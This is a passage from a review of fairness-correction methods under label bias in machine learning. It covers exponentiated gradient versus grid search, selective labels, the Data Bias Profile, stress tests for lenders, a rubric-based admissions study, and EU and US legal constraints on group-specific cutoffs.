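- The two methods may have had different targets, since Sharma's list of the methods that aimed at equalised odds leaves out grid search.

The base classifier matters too, since grid search probably often settled on rejecting nearly everybody in Adult when it used a support vector machine.

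Other results suggest that randomisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Agarwal and colleagues found that, without injected bias, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data but very closely matched exponentiated gradient on test data. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulations, grid search with 30,000 records came close to the best rule even when a large share of positives had been removed. Adaptive reweighing, which is deterministic, was among the best methods, and calibrated equalised odds was unstable despite being randomised. Randomisation also has a practical drawback, as Agarwal and Deshpande note, because the same person may get a different answer on a second application.

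### Whether the target depends on the label

As described earlier, random removals and flips leave the recorded true positive rates correct, so a method that enforces equal opportunity on the biased records enforces the right constraint.

Random removal leaves the true positive rate intact as a target but makes it the hardest target to measure, because few positive examples remain. In Adult at β_pos = 0.1, about 120 of the nearly 10,000 remaining women are high earners. The standard error of their estimated true positive rate can therefore reach 4.6 percentage points, compared with at most about 0.5 for the women's acceptance rate.

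Three of the four methods that aimed at equalised odds, or part of it, had a smaller EOD spread than the uncorrected classifier. This is weak evidence that the target helps, because EOD measures one half of equalised odds. Baumann's simulations isolated the effect of the target by applying demographic parity thresholds and equal opportunity thresholds to the same trained classifier. Demographic parity did better when label errors fell mainly on borderline people, but neither target was best under every bias. Nobody has run the equivalent test with random flips and removals on the methods in the toolkit comparison. It would be easy with exponentiated gradient, which accepts any of these constraints as a setting.

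### Use of the group at prediction

The group-specific cutoffs above require each person's group. Without it, Zeng and colleagues show that the best cutoff for demographic parity depends on how strongly someone's features (x) suggest membership of each group:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{\Pr(a \mid x)}{p_a} - \frac{\Pr(d \mid x)}{p_d}\right)$$

With λ = 0.12 and the loan example's group sizes, someone who certainly belongs to the disadvantaged group has a cutoff of 0.35, as before. If the features make membership only 80% likely, the cutoff is 0.40. If they make it 40% likely, which is the group's share of the population, the cutoff is 0.5 and there is no correction. A method that can't use group membership therefore has less power to correct unfairness when proxies are weak. It may also have less to correct, because weak proxies make it harder for an uncorrected classifier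 to learn the biased pattern for one group.

In the toolkit comparison, only prejudice remover and the three post-processing methods need group membership at prediction, so the effect of needing it is hard to separate from the effect of post-processing. Agarwal and colleagues removed this difference by giving every method group membership in both training and prediction. On data without injected bias, exponentiated gradient still generally matched or beat reweighing and post-processing, so its advantage there can't come from doing without group membership.

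Their post-processing method adjusted scores and reduced the gaps to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its error was only sometimes higher than that of exponentiated gradient. The toolkit's equalised-odds adjustment instead works on yes-or-no predictions, which may explain much of its loss of accuracy.

### Which data the correction learns from

Every method in the toolkit comparison received only biased data, so access to unbiased data can't explain the ranking there. In other studies, however, this feature has the clearest isolated effect. In the mammogram experiment, clean validation labels repaired almost all of the damage to the Hologic group even though the training labels stayed biased. Similarly, in the face-photograph experiment, Fair-BADS became less fair on LFW-A when CLIP's predictions replaced its unbiased reference set.

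The equivalence result suggests why a little trustworthy data can help a lot. For a single fairness constraint, once the classifier's scores exist, the correction depends on only one number, λ. Random removal preserves the ranking within each group, so a small clean sample may be enough to choose λ. For demographic parity, the sample doesn't need labels. With 1,000 people from each group, the standard error of the gap in acceptance rates is about two percentage points.

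Clean data at this stage can't repair everything, though. It barely helped the small Fujifilm group.

### Base classifier and settings

Switching from logistic regression to a support vector machine left exponentiated gradient's average EOD on Adult almost unchanged but more than doubled adaptive reweighing's. This comparison isolates the effect of the base classifier within each method, but it covers only two linear models. Neural networks and decision trees may respond differently to weights.

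The allowed size of the gap is an equally important setting. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They also report the ideal classifier's accuracies for equal opportunity on their artificial data.

| Allowed gap | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.757 |
| 0.20 | 0.753 |
| 0.10 | 0.745 |
| 0 | 0.731 |

The last step adds more error than the first two combined. Some of the equalised-odds adjustment's extra error may come from a stricter target, because it requires exact equality on the records it learns from, while exponentiated gradient stops once the gap is within its tolerance. The toolkit comparison excluded some methods because they were too sensitive to their settings, so it probably understates how much settings matter.

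### The missing ablation

No experiment described here has isolated the effect of feedback or randomisation under injected bias, though these are the two features people are most likely to credit for the leading methods' results. An ablation, which changes one component of a method at a time, could do so. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) describes the output of exponentiated gradient as a sparse mixture of classifiers, so researchers could extract its few members and test each one separately.

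| Version | Source of the penalties | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Feedback | Mixture |
| Its best single member | Feedback | One classifier |
| Coarse grid search | Short preset list | One classifier |
| Coarse grid search with mixing | Short preset list | Mixture of candidates |
| Fine grid search | Long preset list | One classifier |
| Coarse grid search, clean selection | Short preset list | One classifier, chosen on clean data |

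All six versions would need the same fairness constraint, tolerance, base classifier and access to group membership. If the best single member were as stable as the full mixture, randomisation could not explain exponentiated gradient's success. If mixing alone stabilised the coarse grid, randomisation would be a good explanation. An improvement from the fine grid would suggest that grid search's weakness comes from coarse resolution, and an improvement from clean selection would suggest that it comes from choosing a model on biased records.

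With the original 110 versions of the training data and five repetitions, this takes 3,300 runs per data set, compared with 49,500 for the whole toolkit comparison. Adult would be a better data set to use than German Credit, which is much smaller. Adding Zeng and colleagues' three matched versions to the same runs would test the families themselves, since all three would have the same target and tolerance.

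## How far do the results carry over to deployed systems?

Even a well-designed ablation would rank the methods on public benchmarks, using errors that researchers added. A lender choosing a method has only its own records, doesn't know what is wrong with them, and has no clean test set to check the result against.

### How clean are the clean test sets?

Experiments that inject bias into benchmark datasets treat the original data as the truth. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that they use "unbiased" test set to mean only a random sample of the original data.

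The label in COMPAS is supposed to record whether a defendant reoffended within two years, but it comes from arrest records, so a defendant whose new crime is never detected by police gets the favourable label. Ceccon and colleagues note that US policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against black people. In their version of COMPAS, 61% of white defendants and 48% of African-American defendants have the favourable label.

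If both groups reoffended at the same rate and nobody was arrested by mistake, the recorded gap would mean that police caught white reoffenders only three quarters as often as African-American ones. If police also caught every African-American reoffender, a perfect classifier would give the favourable prediction to 48% of each group. Those predictions would cover all the African-American defendants with a favourable label but only 78% of the white ones, for an EOD of 0.22 on the recorded labels. Exponentiated gradient averaged an EOD of 0.029 on COMPAS in the main comparison. Nobody knows how close this scenario is to the truth, but if it is close, a small EOD on COMPAS is a sign of unfairness.

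The scenario also includes undetected reoffenders in the advantaged group, who are negatives recorded as positives. The usual recipe can't produce this kind of error because it leaves that group's data unchanged.

*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for documenting fairness methods, cites two earlier papers as showing that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are not appropriate for benchmarking such methods. Those are three of the four real data sets in the main comparison. On the fourth, Bank, several methods probably rejected nearly everybody.

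Existing errors also shift the scale of the experiment. If a share ν₀ of the disadvantaged group's positives already had the wrong label, flipping a further share ν makes the total

$$1-(1-\nu_0)(1-\nu)$$

If the original data already has an error rate of ν₀ = 0.2, an experiment that adds errors at ν = 0.4 tests a combined rate of 0.52. At that rate, an ideal uncorrected classifier with access to group membership would reject everyone in the affected group. The level at which a method fails on a benchmark is therefore not a safe limit for other data. The experiments do show how much each method's results change as known errors are added, which is useful even when the original data is flawed.

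### Real errors depend on who people are

Equal opportunity looks robust in theory because the injected errors are random within a group, but real errors rarely are. Akpinar and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that selects patients for a treatment using past health-care costs instead of medical need. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members must be sicker to incur the same costs. Equalised odds on the cost label then compares equally expensive patients rather than equally sick ones, so the hospital can satisfy the constraint and still select minority patients only when they are sicker than the others.

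An organisation also doesn't know the size or direction of the bias in its data. Its data set corresponds to one unknown point, which may lie outside the main comparison's grid, so the grid average is a poor forecast of how a method will perform on it. Validation data usually contain the same errors as the training data, and Ceccon and colleagues warn that this makes label bias especially likely to go unnoticed.

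### When only accepted people have outcomes

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Similarly, an employer normally observes success only among the people it hired (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*). This problem, called selective labels, can reverse the apparent direction of the bias.

In the earlier four-block loan population, half of each group would repay. Suppose the lender has always accepted the top two blocks of advantaged applicants but only the top block of disadvantaged ones.

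| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Applicants with a known outcome | 300 | 100 |
| Of those, repaid | 240 | 90 |
| Recorded base rate | 80% | 90% |
| True base rate | 50% | 50% |

Past discrimination has made the disadvantaged group look less likely to default. Reweighing would try to remove this apparent advantage by giving each of the 10 disadvantaged defaulters a weight of 1.75 and each of the 60 advantaged defaulters a weight of 0.88. This would make the model less favorable to the group that the lender has already treated worse.

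Testing on these records doesn't show how fair a policy is. Outcomes are known only for people who were accepted, so the old policy appears to have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and an equal opportunity difference (EOD) of zero, when its real EOD is 0.35.

No choice of β_pos and β_neg reproduces this, because whole blocks of people are missing rather than a random draw from the group. The recorded repayment rate is still right in the top block. The other disadvantaged blocks have no recorded outcomes, so the classifier has to apply the pattern it learned from the advantaged group. That works here only because both groups have the same pattern in this example. It would also fail if loan officers had relied on something not in the file, such as an interview, because accepted people would then differ from rejected people with the same recorded features.

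### Small tables and two groups

Most of the evidence comes from linear models, tables of 1,000 to about 45,000 rows, and a single sensitive attribute with two values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more widely in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, though they injected no bias. They ran eight methods on 44 tasks built from five tabular data sets and four types of model, and some of the tasks combined two sensitive attributes.

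Earlier studies of images and text had found "levelling down", where a method closes the gap between groups by making predictions worse for the advantaged group without helping the disadvantaged one. On tabular data, Chen and colleagues found something closer to a transfer from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%, depending on the method. If fairness methods already behave this differently on tabular and image data without added bias, their rankings on tabular data are a weak guide to how they behave on images when bias is added to the training data.

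Helping the disadvantaged group may not require making the advantaged group worse off. When Chen and colleagues applied the best available method only to the disadvantaged group, that group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy stayed comparable. The total share of people accepted was only 0.01 higher on average than when the method was applied to everyone. However, this approach deliberately treats the two groups differently, which may be unlawful.

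The restriction to two groups is more serious. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for one attribute worsened unfairness on another, and Defrance and colleagues observe that most older methods can handle only attributes with two values. Dividing people into finer groups also leaves little data in each. If one in ten of the 400 disadvantaged loan applicants also belongs to a second minority, that subgroup has 40 people, about 20 of them positives. At β_pos = 0.25, about five positives remain, too few for any method to learn much from.

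### Three explanations for the same records

An organisation generally can't measure the bias in its own data, because different combinations of truth and bias produce identical records. It therefore can't use such a measurement to look up the method that copes best with that bias.

Suppose the lender's file holds 100 disadvantaged applicants in each of the four blocks, and the recorded repayment shares are 54%, 42%, 18% and 6%. At least three explanations fit these shares exactly. The last two columns give the true error for disadvantaged applicants under two possible rules.

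| Explanation | True repayment share by block | True base rate | Error if top block accepted | Error if top two accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The records are right | 54%, 42%, 18%, 6% | 30% | 28% | 32% |
| Label bias, ν = 0.4 | 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Half the positives are missing | 70%, 59%, 31%, 11% | 46% | 34% | 29% |

Accepting the second block adds mistakes if the records are right, and rejecting it adds mistakes if either of the other explanations is true. Base rates, accuracy, recorded fairness measures and anything else the lender can compute from the file are the same in all three cases, so even a million more records of the same kind would not show which one is true.

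Favier and colleagues proposed a partial test that can separate the possible explanations, but it relies on the assumption that people with the same features are equally likely to repay whatever their group, which is the point in dispute. The test would point to label bias here because each recorded share in the disadvantaged group is exactly 0.6 times its counterpart in the advantaged group, where the shares are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%.

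### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues nevertheless propose measuring what can be measured. Their Data Bias Profile describes a data set with three numbers, none of which needs clean labels:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's.
- **Separation difference** is meant to pick up label bias. It compares how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives in each group.
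- **Proxy strength** is the same measure as in their injection experiments.

The separation difference is the average of two differences. The first is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group, where AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. The second is the chance that an advantaged positive outranks a disadvantaged negative, minus the chance that a disadvantaged positive outranks an advantaged negative.

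For the loan file above, with a classifier that takes group membership as an input, the within-group figures are 0.85 and 0.75 and the mixed figures are 0.91 and 0.71, so the separation difference is about 0.15. With identical groups and clean labels it would be zero, so the measure responds to label bias. But it is about 0.15 whether the records are right or half the positives are missing.

To test the profile, Ceccon and colleagues injected one problem at a time, this time into both the training and test data, since an organisation would face the problem in both. Each measure mostly rose with the problem it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat under the others. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed as they flipped labels. This failure is a concern because there are doubts about how the COMPAS labels were produced.

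Their case study tested whether the profile can predict when an intervention will help. Adult, grouped by marital status, has a high separation difference and strong proxies, while Folktables, grouped by ethnicity, is low on both. They removed from each data set the feature most strongly correlated with the group. Unfairness fell sharply on Adult and hardly changed on Folktables, as expected from the profiles. Record counts alone would have led to the opposite prediction, because the representation difference is 0.78 for Folktables and about −0.04 for Adult.

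This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers two data sets and one intervention, and proxy strength alone would have given the same prediction. The team measured unfairness as the gap on the original labels, so the experiment can't show that the new classifiers were actually fairer. The team also didn't use profiles to choose between methods such as reweighing and exponentiated gradient. They call the profile a prototype, give no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

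### Stress tests and better labels

If the lender can't learn β and ν from its file, it can at least find out which decisions depend on them. Let b stand for β_pos/β_neg and η̃ for the recorded repayment probability. Inverting the earlier formula gives the true probability:

$$\eta = \frac{\tilde\eta}{\tilde\eta + b\,(1-\nu-\tilde\eta)}$$

Here is the second disadvantaged block, with a recorded share of 42%, across a range that a lender might consider plausible.

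| | ν = 0 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 42% | 47% | 53% |
| b = 0.75 | 49% | 54% | 60% |
| b = 0.5 | 59% | 64% | 69% |

Accepting the second block is the better choice in six of the nine combinations. The top block stays above 50% in all nine, and the third never exceeds 37%. The lender's uncertainty about its data therefore affects only the decision on the second block, so that is where it should spend money on finding out more. The range has to come from outside the file, for example from what loan officers know about past practice, and it should include values of b above 1 if the bias might favour the group. The formula assumes that errors are random within the group. A more cautious test would let ν differ between blocks.

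A second kind of stress test adds further bias to the organisation's own training data and retrains each candidate method to see which methods' decisions change a lot. It can't show which method is right. Akpinar and colleagues built their tool partly for this use. They think it could be informative where the user already knows what kind of bias is present and can extrapolate from the effect of added bias to the effect of the existing bias. Neither condition is easy to check, and in 2022 the researchers considered the tool ready only for research and teaching.

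Better labels would help more than any of this, and even a small number would be useful. If the lender carefully rechecked the outcomes of 50 people in the second block, it should find that about 70% repaid under the label-bias explanation and 42% under the other two. The standard error is about seven points, so the check would usually show whether label bias is the right explanation. Rechecking can't distinguish correct records from missing positives, though, because the labels that remain in the file are right in both cases. The lender would also need outcomes for people who would otherwise never have entered the file. It could approve 100 random applicants from the block and wait to see how many repay. It should expect 42 if the records are correct and 59 if positives are missing, with a standard error of about five points. The lender would lose money on the applicants who defaulted.

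Ceccon and colleagues recommend collecting several candidate labels for the same people and choosing among them with expert help. They would also prioritise evaluation over training when using scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups, because a reliable test set can reveal a problem that would otherwise be missed.

### Admissions with a rubric

Isley and colleagues instead restricted what the model can learn from. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 cycle, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. They treated these scores as the truth, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same average from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

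The standard approach turns essays, CVs, transcripts and letters into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Isley and colleagues fitted a linear model to about 1,000 of these numbers and left gender out. A second model could still identify an applicant's gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues from the texts before embedding them lowered the AUC only to 0.81.

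To measure bias, they rewrote each application to look as if it came from a man or a woman and compared the predicted scores. The male version's average advantage, in points, closely followed

$$-0.67 + 2b \times 0.912$$

The factor 0.912 reflects how strongly the rewriting changed the apparent gender of the embeddings. At b = 2.5 the advantage is 3.9 points, and a policy of admitting the top 20% would have admitted almost no women.

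The −0.67 means that the model favoured women when no bias was added, although a model with richer information showed almost no such preference. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed something relevant to the scores and correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a proxy for it. Omitted information can thus look exactly like label bias, and it can also hide label bias. By the formula, the two effects cancel when b is about 0.37, so an audit of this kind would find nothing wrong with a model trained on labels with that much bias.

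The alternative was a rubric of 396 items that admissions staff consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of each recommendation. Language models scored every application on every item. Models trained on these scores showed almost no bias in the rewriting test. Across all levels of b, they selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores.

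The rubric models were more accurate than the embedding models when measured against the original scores, but less accurate when measured against the biased scores. An organisation that had only the biased scores would therefore have picked the wrong model using ordinary validation.

The test favoured the rubric, since the officers' scores presumably rest on much the same criteria. The injected bias was again random within each gender, and the study compared rubrics with other ways of representing text, not with the nine methods from the toolkit comparison. A rubric also can't stop biased labels from distorting the weight of a legitimate item. If women do more public service, labels biased against women will make public service look less valuable. And writing a good rubric took a long collaboration with the admissions staff, which many organisations won't pay for.

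### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act regulates data bias in "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and a lender or hospital should address there how its label differs from the outcome it cares about. Article 10 does not set a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, or say whether to use pre-, in- or post-processing methods.

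These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some models trained on biased data will stay outside these rules for a while.

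Technical standards might eventually define adequate bias mitigation, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

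The amending regulation also widened an exception to the EU's special protection of data on ethnicity, health and some other characteristics. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers of AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This seems to suit methods such as exponentiated gradient, which need group membership only during training. Post-processing needs every new applicant's group membership for as long as the system runs, which is harder to reconcile with the duty to delete. This problem doesn't arise for data on sex or age, which is not specially protected.

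Even where Article 10 or Article 4a permits processing group data, neither settles whether a system may apply a different cutoff to each group. That depends on equality law. EU directives prohibit less favourable treatment because of sex or ethnic origin in employment and in access to goods and services, with an exception for positive action. The Court of Justice has interpreted that exception narrowly in employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that left room for individual assessment. A fixed lower cutoff for one group looks more like the automatic priority in *Kalanke* than the preference in *Marschall*.

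US law differs by sector. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act expressly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on similar grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction, which makes openly group-specific loan thresholds very risky. For university admissions, Isley and colleagues think deployed models probably can't include gender. They add that even removing gender information to equalise admission rates might count as unlawful balancing, although legal scholars disagree.

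A lender could argue that separate cutoffs favor neither group, because under label bias a recorded probability of 0.35 in one group means the same true chance of repayment as 0.5 in the other. The argument is sound if the bias is real and roughly the assumed size. To support it, the lender would need evidence such as rechecked labels or randomly approved loans, because its ordinary records are equally consistent with the labels being accurate.
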